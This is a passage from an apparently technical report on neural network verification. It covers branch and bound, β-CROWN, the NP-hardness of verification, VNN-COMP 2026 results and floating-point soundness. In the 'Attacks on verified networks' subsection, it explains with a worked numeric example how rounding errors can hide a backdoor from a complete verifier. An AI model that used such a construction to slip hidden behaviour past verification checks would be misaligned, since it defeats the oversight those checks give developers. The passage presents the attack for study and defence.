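If δ = 0, then t must be 0, so y equals z and the ReLU is active. If δ = 1, then y must be 0 and the ReLU is inactive. A ReLU that is already decided needs no binary variable. The example has two binary variables and therefore four combinations:

| p | q | Condition on x | Largest s |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 |
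| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 | impossible |
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 0.5, which proves the property. A solver normally avoids going through the whole table by first letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the task into an ordinary linear program. For p, this again allows every value up to the line (x + 1)/2, so the first bound is 0.75. The solver then fixes the binary variables one by one until the bound is low enough to prove the property.

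The encoding only works if each ReLU's input has known limits l and u. Tight limits leave fewer ReLUs undecided and bring the first bound closer to the true value. General-purpose solvers struggled in 2017. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple ACAS Xu queries to the commercial solver Gurobi, which solved three in about a second each but failed on the other five within four hours. It ran out of time whenever it had to split. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The encoding is still useful with better bounds. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses it for smaller networks after α-CROWN has calculated the limits, as Kaulen and colleagues describe.

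### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers combine fast relaxations with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, regard branch and bound with optimised linear bounds as the most effective approach at present. The algorithm is short:

1. Put the whole query on a list of open sub-problems.
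2. Take a sub-problem from the list and calculate a bound with a relaxation.
3. If the bound proves the property for this sub-problem, discard the sub-problem.
4. Otherwise, take the input at which the relaxation violates the property and run the real network on it. If the network violates the property too, report a counterexample and stop.
5. If it does not, split the sub-problem into two and put both parts on the list.
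6. Repeat from step 2. If the list is empty, the property is proved. If the time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

In the example, α-CROWN first returns 0.75. The relaxation violates the property at x = 0.5, but the network itself outputs 0.5 there, so this is a false alarm. The verifier then splits at x = 0.

If x is at most 0, both ReLUs are inactive and s = 0.

If x is at least 0, p is active and equals x. The input of q now lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With the slope α = 1, the lower line gives q ≥ x − 0.5, and therefore

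s ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5

Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the property after three bound calculations. CROWN's simple area rule would also have given α = 1 after the split, since u and |l| are equal there.

Relaxations that take less computation need more splits. With zonotopes, the bound for x between 0 and 1 is still 0.75, so the verifier needs a second split at x = 0.5. With intervals, the bound for a piece of width w between 0.5 and 1 is 0.5 + w, so the verifier must cut this range into five pieces of width 0.1. To prove s ≤ 0.51, it would need 50 pieces with intervals, but still only the split at zero with linear bounds.

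### Where to split

The split at x = 0 halves the range of the input and also decides p, because the input of p is x itself. In larger networks, splitting the input and splitting on a ReLU are different strategies. Splitting the input works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 32 boxes, whereas doing the same for the 3,072 values of a small colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷². Verifiers therefore usually split on ReLUs for images. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes input splitting for control problems, where a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

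Which ReLU is split also matters. A common rule estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the one with the largest estimate. A more careful variant calculates the actual bounds for a few candidates before choosing one.

The verifier must also choose which sub-problem to examine next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with those that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. The method estimates this from how far the bound misses the property and how many splits have already made the relaxation more accurate. On 690 queries about image classifiers, the tool was up to 80 times faster than existing approaches. It gains most when a counterexample exists, because finding one ends the search. If there is none, the verifier has to deal with every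 sub-problem, whatever the order.

### Split conditions inside the bounds

Splitting on a ReLU deep inside the network adds a condition to each sub-problem, for example that the sum entering the ReLU is positive. This condition usually does not correspond to a smaller box of inputs, so simple bound propagation cannot use it fully. Older verifiers solved a linear program for each sub-problem, which takes much longer. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed how to include the condition in the linear bounds.

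Suppose the verifier splits on q and considers the half in which q is active, so x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and q = x − 0.5. With the old upper line for p, it gets

s ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − (x − 0.5) = 1 − 0.5x

Over the full range from −1 to 1, the maximum of this expression is 1.5, at x = −1. But x = −1 does not belong to this half. β-CROWN therefore adds the term β(x − 0.5), where β is any number that is not negative. In this half, the term is never negative either, so the upper bound remains valid:

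s ≤ 1 − 0.5x + β(x − 0.5)

With β = 0.5, x cancels and the bound is 0.75 instead of 1.5. The verifier uses gradient descent to find good values for β and the slopes α together. It can also tighten the limits l and u of the other ReLUs. In this half, x is at least 0.5, so p is also active and s is exactly 0.5.

The same terms reveal sub-problems that contain no inputs at all. If p is inactive and q is active, then s = 0.5 − x, and the ordinary bound over the full range is 1.5. No ReLU is left to split, so the verifier would be stuck, even though no x can be both below 0 and above 0.5. Adding a term for each condition gives

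s ≤ 0.5 − x + 3(x − 0.5) − 2x = −1

This proves the property for the empty case. With larger multipliers, the bound falls without limit, which shows that there is no such input.

Because β-CROWN consists of the same matrix operations as running a network, a GPU can process thousands of sub-problems together. Wang and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 benchmarks, it was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. It is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2021 and 2025.

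### Why some queries are hard

No known method is fast on every query. The reason is that a ReLU network can represent logic puzzles of a kind called 3-SAT. Such a puzzle consists of variables that are true or false and a list of clauses with three entries each, such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

The task is to find values that make every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that solutions are easy to check, but an algorithm that could solve any 3-SAT problem efficiently would also solve thousands of other hard problems efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

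Sälzer and Lange translate this very puzzle into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − A. A clause with the entries a, b and c becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results for the three clauses. For A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 0, the second clause fails and the sum is 2. If A is 0 instead, all clauses hold and the sum is 3.

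However, a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, each clause returns 1, so every puzzle would appear to have a solution. The network therefore needs one more output for each input x:

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5

This is zero only for x = 0 and x = 1. The query is then whether some input makes all these extra outputs 0 and the sum 3. Such an input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that settled all queries efficiently would also solve all 3-SAT puzzles efficiently. Katz and colleagues had used the same idea, but their extra output also allowed values such as 0.5. Sälzer and Lange corrected this and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

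The search for a counterexample is in NP because, if we know which ReLUs are active for a counterexample, the rest is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

### What the worst case means in practice

NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries, and networks that recognise objects or steer aircraft are not built to encode logic problems. The 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, a 91-digit number, but Reluplex needed on average only about 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network for the head-on property from the previous section. Most combinations never occur within the input set, and bounds rule out many others at once. In local robustness queries with a small ε, the states of many ReLUs are fixed from the start.

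Assuming that 3-SAT has no efficient algorithm, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every query. CROWN always finishes in a predictable time, so it must sometimes return "unknown". Faster hardware helps only up to a point, because in the worst case each additional undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases.

A proof by branch and bound can also be much larger than a counterexample, because it has to cover every sub-problem, and there may be millions. A developer can't tell in advance whether a query will take seconds or days. Reluplex gave no answer on one of the ACAS Xu properties, which concerned a single network.

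The number of ReLUs is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The difficulty also depends on how many of the ReLUs are decided and how wide the input set is, so a small network can be harder to verify than a large one. Developers can influence the difficulty when they train the network.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

The function s from the beginning of this section can also be written with one ReLU inside another:

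s(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

Every input gives the same output as before, but interval bounds are now enough to prove the property without splitting. The inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the input of the outer ReLU lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and its output between 0 and 0.5. The result therefore also lies between 0 and 0.5. The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's weights and structure as well as on the function it computes.

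Interval-bound training adjusts a network's weights using the box of all images within a distance ε of an example image, whereas ordinary training uses only the example itself. It calculates interval bounds for the class scores over this box, then adjusts the weights to raise the lowest possible score of the correct class relative to the highest possible scores of the other classes. If the correct class's lowest score is above the highest scores of all the others, the network is provably robust around that image. Developers usually begin with a tiny ε and increase it gradually, because the bounds of an untrained network are too wide to be useful. CORA offers a related method that trains with zonotopes.

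Without such training, provable robustness can be very limited. In 2018, Zhang, Weng and colleagues examined an ordinary seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. On average, they could rule out a switch to one randomly chosen wrong class only if no pixel value changed by more than 0.0017. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than half the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. Later verifiers can prove robustness to larger changes, but only if the network is actually robust to them.

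This training makes the network less accurate. Interval bounds are often too pessimistic, so the training penalises even weights that would have worked well and been robust. It also takes account of images that no camera would record, and the network can no longer use fine details that help to distinguish similar classes but that a change of size ε could erase.

The two provably robust networks from the previous section, which Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on the 2026 competition, illustrate how much accuracy a network can lose when it is trained to be provably robust. Networks trained only for accuracy can classify well over 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 84% for the robust network with the smaller ε and 57% for the other. The robust networks' certified accuracies are lower still, because no proof is available for many of the images they classify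 correctly. Some of these images have a counterexample nearby. For others, the network may well be robust, and this could still be proved with a better verifier or more computing time.

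## What current verifiers can prove, and how network size limits them

Many benchmarks in the previous sections come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which compares verifiers every year on the same queries. In Lisbon in July 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,373 queries in the regular track. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

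### The 2026 competition

According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers run all tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Ten of the 13 teams chose a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the other three chose one with 64 cores and no GPU. Each query has a time limit. The limits within a benchmark, a set of related queries, should add up to at most six hours, but two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026.

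A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points and "unknown" scores none. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels 15 correct ones. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. With 24 benchmarks in the regular track, the highest possible score is 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Developers | Score | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
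| 2 | Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | CEA List | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | Technical University of Munich | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 665.3 | 1,551 |

Vibecheck is a new verifier that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. It combines known techniques such as zonotopes, optimised slopes and branch and bound, and it nearly matched a tool that researchers have been improving for years.

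SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that searches for a counterexample with gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a query. It still settled 46% of the queries, mostly by finding counterexamples. It proved only 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN.

In 2025, there were 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, meaning that fewer than half of the participants had voted for them. Kaulen and colleagues list α,β-CROWN first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA. The two years' scores are not comparable because the benchmarks changed.

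The 94% is also weak evidence of how often a verifier would succeed on a new network. Almost a third of the queries come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, but some designers removed easy queries from their benchmarks. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses small photographs in 100 classes, leaves out every image for which CROWN alone finds a proof, so SuperSimple proved nothing there. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. Many teams also tune their tools for each benchmark, which an ordinary user might not be able to do.

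It is more informative to look at the failures. α,β-CROWN did not settle 209 queries, and 200 of these concern image classifiers.

### ACAS Xu then and now

Queries about the ACAS Xu networks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 queries. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The first 45 queries in the published running times appear to test the property that Reluplex took about 110 hours to check on 41 networks. PyRAT proved it for all 45 networks in less than three seconds each.

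Faster hardware explains only part of this progress. The tool nnenum settled 183 of the queries without a GPU, though it got another one wrong.

The ACAS Xu networks suit current methods because they have only five inputs, so verifiers can split the input ranges. A new benchmark in the extended track tests whether 31 of the networks are monotonic. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties, so the results do not show whether the tools could also prove such a property.

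### Why the number of parameters misleads

People often describe the size of a network by its number of parameters, meaning its weights and offsets. The results from 2026 show how little this number says about the difficulty of a query:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
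| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 15 |

The network with 275 parameters is part of a proof that a learned controller keeps a small drone stable. Only two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, proved any of its properties. Yet PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 500,000 times as many parameters.

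One reason is that some VGG-16 queries change only one pixel. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, and the layer has 64 units at each image position. One pixel therefore affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. The effect spreads in later layers, but a one-pixel change is often too weak to make many ReLUs undecided.

The other reason is that verifiers split on ReLUs, not on weights. About 103 million of VGG-16's parameters belong to a single layer with 4,096 ReLUs. These weights use memory and computing time, but the verifier has at most 4,096 ReLUs to split on in that layer.

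### What makes a query hard

Verifiers can handle even very large networks if the networks have few inputs. One benchmark contains artificial networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, and five tools settled all 32 queries. Connecting an image network to a generative model also leaves few inputs to verify over. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images that a generator produces from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 queries.

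The width of the input set matters because it determines how many ReLUs are undecided. The network s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) from the previous section required a split for x between −1 and 1. For the same network with x between 0.6 and 0.8, both ReLUs are active, so linear bounds give the exact result, 0.5.

A wide input set can also make the property false. In the traffic-sign benchmark, pixel values can change by up to 15 brightness steps. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, so most of the proofs failed because the network violates the property, not because of the verifier's limits.

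The Relusplitter benchmark varies the number of undecided ReLUs directly. Its designers take a network and build another one that computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. Here is a simple way to do this. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between 1 and 3, so the ReLU is active and returns z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also returns z, but both of its ReLUs are undecided. If the verifier uses the slope 0.5 for the lower line, its upper bound is z + 0.5 instead of z. The property is as true as before but harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries in this benchmark, PyRAT settled 94, and SuperSimple, which cannot split, only 52.

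Networks trained to be provably robust can still be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images with the standard network and 14.3% with a wider one. For changes of up to 8/255, it timed out on 1.3% with both the standard and the wider network. The larger changes were easier to verify because the developers had trained those networks for them.

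The open cases leave developers unsure how robust a network is. The wider 2/255 network has a certified accuracy of 60%, but the figure could be as high as 75% if the network is robust around all the images that α,β-CROWN left open. Across the six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 images after 1,000 seconds each, a total of more than 800 hours of computing.

### Transformers

The type of non-linear function also matters, and transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, use more difficult ones than ReLU. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, lets each patch take in information from the others. For one patch, it works like this:

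1. Compute a score for every patch j: sⱼ = q · kⱼ
2. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax function: wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))
3. Form the weighted sum: w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

The network calculates q, the kⱼ and the vⱼ from the patches with ordinary weighted sums. Unlike the fixed weights in an ordinary layer, the attention weights depend on the image, so when the image varies, the verifier has to bound products of two varying quantities. For example, if q and k both equal some x between −1 and 1, their product x² is never negative, but a method that treats q and k as independent has to allow every value from −1 to 1.

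Softmax loosens the bounds further because each weight depends on all the scores. With two patches whose scores both lie between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The weights add up to 1, so if v₁ and v₂ are both 10, the result is always 10. A method that bounds the two weights separately can only prove that the result lies between 2.4 and 17.6.

Splitting helps less than it does for ReLUs, because softmax stays curved no matter how often the verifier splits. For example, if both scores lie between 0 and 1, the separate bounds are still 5.4 and 14.6. Linear bounds are tighter because they capture some of the connections, but they also lose precision at every product and softmax.

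The competition's two vision transformers are tiny, with only two or three layers. The designers replaced layer normalisation, a common step that rescales each value using the other values, with a version that becomes linear after training. The networks classify only about 60% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each query allows changes of one brightness step and has a time limit of 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and Vibecheck proved 111. The designers had removed images whose properties were easy to prove and images for which they found a counterexample, so the share proved would be different for an unfiltered set.

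ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. This result needs independent confirmation because, as Ladner and colleagues point out, a benchmark with hardly any known counterexamples may not expose an unsound verifier. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN.

Transformers are much easier to verify when few inputs vary. The cGAN benchmark includes transformers with a generator and only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 queries.

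### Using several GPUs

Verifying a large network can also take more memory than a GPU has. CROWN has to store both the weights and the coefficients of the linear expressions it passes backwards through the network. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large models so that these data can be spread over several GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficients across GPUs. In a test with 262,144 ReLUs in one layer, the weights alone took up about 4 GB. CROWN needed 26.8 GB on a single GPU and 13.5 GB on each of two. The GPUs would have to exchange a lot of data to calculate accurate bounds for the ReLUs inside the divided layers, so the method uses interval bounds there. The resulting bounds are still sound but get looser as the network gets deeper. For a network with two layers of 256 units, they matched the ordinary bounds almost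 exactly. With six layers, they differed by more than 700, which makes them useless for most proofs.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights. Before each layer, every GPU collects the complete weights of that layer, and it deletes them afterwards. The calculation is unchanged, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. The memory requirements of the two techniques can be estimated with a simple formula. Let the network have d layers of h units, let C be the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once, and let P be the number of GPUs. Each GPU then stores roughly this many numbers:

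| Method | Numbers stored per GPU |
|---|---|
| Single GPU | (d + C)h² |
| Tensor parallelism | (d + C)h²/P |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | (d/P + 1 + C)h² |

For four layers, one coefficient matrix and two GPUs, this gives 5h², 2.5h² and 4h². In the experiments, full sharding reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39%. This is more than the formula predicts, probably because the single GPU also stored other data.

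Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used full sharding to complete a branch-and-bound proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network. This shows that full sharding works with splitting, but not that it extends verification to larger networks, since this network's weights need only about 15 MB. During branch and bound, the slopes α took up more memory than the weights, and sharding the weights does not reduce the memory needed for the slopes.

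More GPUs can process more sub-problems at once, but in the worst case the number of sub-problems grows too fast for added GPUs to keep up. For networks that its exact methods cannot handle, NNV offers a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### How far this is from a language model

safeNLP is the competition's main benchmark on language, but it does not verify a language model. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns the sentences into numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that follows it, which has 30 inputs, 128 ReLUs and about 4,200 parameters. If Sentence-BERT represents an unusual wording badly, the proof does not help.

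α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, each within 20 seconds. They proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to be robust on such boxes. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters that screen the inputs of a larger system.

These results are very far from covering the most capable language models. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a network that writes text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the competition's larger vision transformer. At the usual 32-bit precision, its weights alone would fill the memory of about 30 of the competition's GPUs.

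Parameter count is a poor guide to verification difficulty, but the other factors also make language models hard to verify. Attention compares every part of the input with every other part. Sixteen image patches give 256 scores, whereas a prompt of 10,000 words gives about 100 million, in each of many attention steps. A language model also produces its answer one piece at a time, using each piece as input for the next, so a proof about a whole answer would have to cover hundreds of consecutive runs.

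Even a successful proof of local robustness would cover very little, because small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt do not include most ways of rephrasing it. Like "detect every pedestrian", the requirement "never give dangerous medical advice" has no formula that a verifier could check.

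## Rounding errors, hardware and faulty verifiers

A verifier usually treats a neural network as a function over the real numbers and proves a property of that function. The deployed network, however, calculates with limited precision on a particular processor, and developers have often rounded its weights to save memory. The verifier also rounds numbers and may contain bugs. A network can therefore violate a property in operation even after a verifier has reported it as proved.

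### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-integers as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation. With 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 decimal digits, the order of addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

If a network's output must not exceed 0.6, the first order violates the property and the second does not.

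Machine-learning software typically uses 32-bit numbers, which keep only about seven digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. Some hardware uses even shorter formats, such as Google's 16-bit bfloat16, in which 256 + 1 gives 256.

A weighted sum in a network can have thousands of terms. A GPU divides them among many cores and combines the partial sums, so the order of addition depends on the hardware and the software library. Manino and colleagues point out that libraries also use different algorithms for the same layer, and that these round differently.

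Rounding can break even a property that is obvious in exact arithmetic. SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), never falls as x rises, but Manino and colleagues show that its 32-bit version can. For x = 15 it returns 0.9375, but for x = 15.00000286 it returns 0.93749994. The denominator should be 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so it is rounded up to 16.0000038.

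Quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer digits, changes the function the network computes. Rounding all the weights and offsets of Bollig's second network to one decimal place lowers its output for (4, 9) from 9.026 to 8.3. Quantisation in practice is usually finer, but a proof about the original network still does not apply to the quantised one. Developers can verify the quantised network instead, although its sums still involve rounding.

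A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds. If a computer adds n numbers a₁, …, aₙ in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or 0.00000006, for 32-bit numbers. For 1,000 terms of size 1, this gives 0.06. The actual error is usually much smaller, so this margin makes some true properties harder to prove. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic, but in Ladner and colleagues' report they claim this only for ordinary processors, not for GPUs.

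### Attacks on verified networks

Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter most when two class scores are almost equal. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such cases. They adjusted the brightness of images until trained image classifiers were only just robust around them. Near this limit, they found adversarial examples that a complete verifier had ruled out. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier returned false proofs.

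Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, considered an attacker who supplies the network. They hid a backdoor in it, meaning a trigger that changes the network's behaviour, and the complete verifier MIPVerify missed it. The attack exploits numbers of very different sizes. A simplified construction shows how this can work:

h = ReLU(x + 1,000,000,000)
d = x − h + 1,000,000,000

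For x between 0 and 1, d is always 0 in exact arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, h rounds to 1,000,000,000. A machine that first calculates x − h loses x to rounding and returns 0, while a machine that first cancels the two large numbers returns x. If a later layer multiplies d by 1,000, then x = 0.8 adds 800 to a class score on the second machine and nothing on the first.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, so this attack is mainly a risk for manufacturers that buy networks from others. Zombori and colleagues could disable their backdoor by changing the weights very slightly, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

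*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites Szász and colleagues (2025), who argue that a verifier can be sound in theory without being sound for the floating-point network that people actually use.

### Wrong answers in the 2025 competition

Rounding also causes trouble without an attacker. Wu (2025) explained in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to participants in the 2025 competition, that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, first accepting a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on their own machine, then allowing a tolerance of 0.000001.

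Kaulen and colleagues list the wrong answers in the regular track, including claimed violations without a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Exact check | With tolerance | Benchmark behind the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no wrong answers in either count.

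The more lenient check produced more errors because the organisers do not know the right answer to most queries. They treat a claimed proof as correct unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. Each additional counterexample they accept can therefore expose another tool's proof as false.

On CIFAR-100, for example, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 properties and found 29 counterexamples. Under the exact check, NNV won this benchmark. With the tolerance, 19 of its proofs counted as wrong and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. It dropped from fifth to sixth place overall, behind nnenum.

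Rounding affected which counterexamples the organisers accepted, but it did not necessarily cause the false proofs. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, runs the network on selected inputs and searches for the network's highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report a proof, which its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". Under the exact check, SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs on safeNLP, although α,β-CROWN settled every query and found only 433 properties true. NNV's statistical method for large networks may explain its many proofs on CIFAR-100.

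A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. The network s from the section on proof methods never exceeds 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.000001, x = 0.5 counts as a counterexample to this true property, because s(0.5) is above 0.499999. Some of the proofs counted as additional errors in the table may therefore be correct.

Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers therefore use a different check for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the input set. If its output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still receives its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof. They run all counterexamples with one fixed software version. This makes the decisions repeatable, but another machine could still give a different result in borderline cases.

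### Benchmarks with known answers

Benchmark designers who know the right answers can detect a false proof even when no tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that the usual gradient-based search rarely finds. In 2025, all 50 of its properties were false by design, yet CORA claimed to prove 18 and NeuralSAT 12. Under the exact check, the organisers scored all 30 claims as correct. They also credited α,β-CROWN with counterexamples to all 50 properties, so they accepted contradictory answers to the same queries.

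The SAT ReLU benchmark uses 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable. Its designer turned them into networks much as Sälzer and Lange's construction does. CORA and NeuralSAT got all 100 right, so a verifier can answer every query correctly on one such benchmark and still give false proofs on another.

Users have to trust that the designers' answers are right. They also have to assume that if a verifier works on these artificial networks, it will also work on their own networks.

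### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also justify each individual answer. Running the network on a counterexample is enough to confirm it. For a proof, the verifier can produce a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses certificates that follow the verifier's case splits. For each final case, the certificate contains multipliers for the network's linear equations. The checker multiplies the equations by them, adds up the results and confirms that the sum is impossible. By the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints contradict each other.

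Take s = p − q again, with p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5). To prove that s stays below 0.6, the certificate assumes that s is at least 0.6 and derives a contradiction in three cases:

| Case | Sum of the equations | Why it is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| p inactive | s + q = 0 | s ≥ 0.6 and q ≥ 0 |
| p active, q inactive | s − x = 0 | s ≥ 0.6 and x ≤ 0.5 |
| p and q active | s − 0.5 = 0 | s ≥ 0.6 |

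In the last case, the equations are s − p + q = 0, p − x = 0 and q − x + 0.5 = 0. With the multipliers 1, 1 and −1, they add up to s − 0.5 = 0. The checker also confirms that the three cases cover every possibility. It does not have to search, and it can calculate with exact fractions.

Certificates for larger networks can be very large because the verifier also records the tighter bounds it derives, each with its own justification. For instance, if the input of a ReLU is at most 7 and its output at most 5, then the input is also at most 5. Many of these bounds are unnecessary. Isac and colleagues trace which bounds each contradiction depends on, delete the others and then try to reduce the dependencies further. Their best algorithm made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while increasing the verifier's running time by 7% to 20%.

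With a certificate, users no longer have to trust the verifier, but they still have to trust the checker and the translation of the network and its property into equations. This kind of certificate also applies to the network computed over real numbers, so it does not cover rounding in the product. Only a few verifiers can produce certificates so far. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring certificates in the competition as a long-term goal.

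### Verifying the code that runs the network

Engineers can account for rounding in the product by verifying the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification tasks written in C. The tasks range from single functions such as SoftSign to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers established some of the correct answers by trying every possible input, which is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number because it has only about 4.3 billion.

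On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the tasks and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the benchmark's first version came out, but progress has been more moderate since the second version appeared in late 2025.

Even a correct proof about the code relies on assumptions about how the computer manages memory and what its math library returns. The C language does not define the exact result of functions such as tanh. Manino and colleagues therefore gave the verifiers explicit code for these functions, but this hardly improved the results.

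Engineers also have to trust the processor and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions and may reorder additions if its settings allow it. A compiler proven correct, such as CompCert, reduces this risk. However, a proof about C code for an ordinary processor does not apply to a GPU version that adds numbers in a different order.

### One definition for running and proving

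Mistakes can also occur when developers convert a network into the format that a verifier reads. George and colleagues give the example of padding, the values that a network assumes beyond the edge of an image. If the converted network uses a different padding rule, the verifier may return a valid proof about the wrong network.

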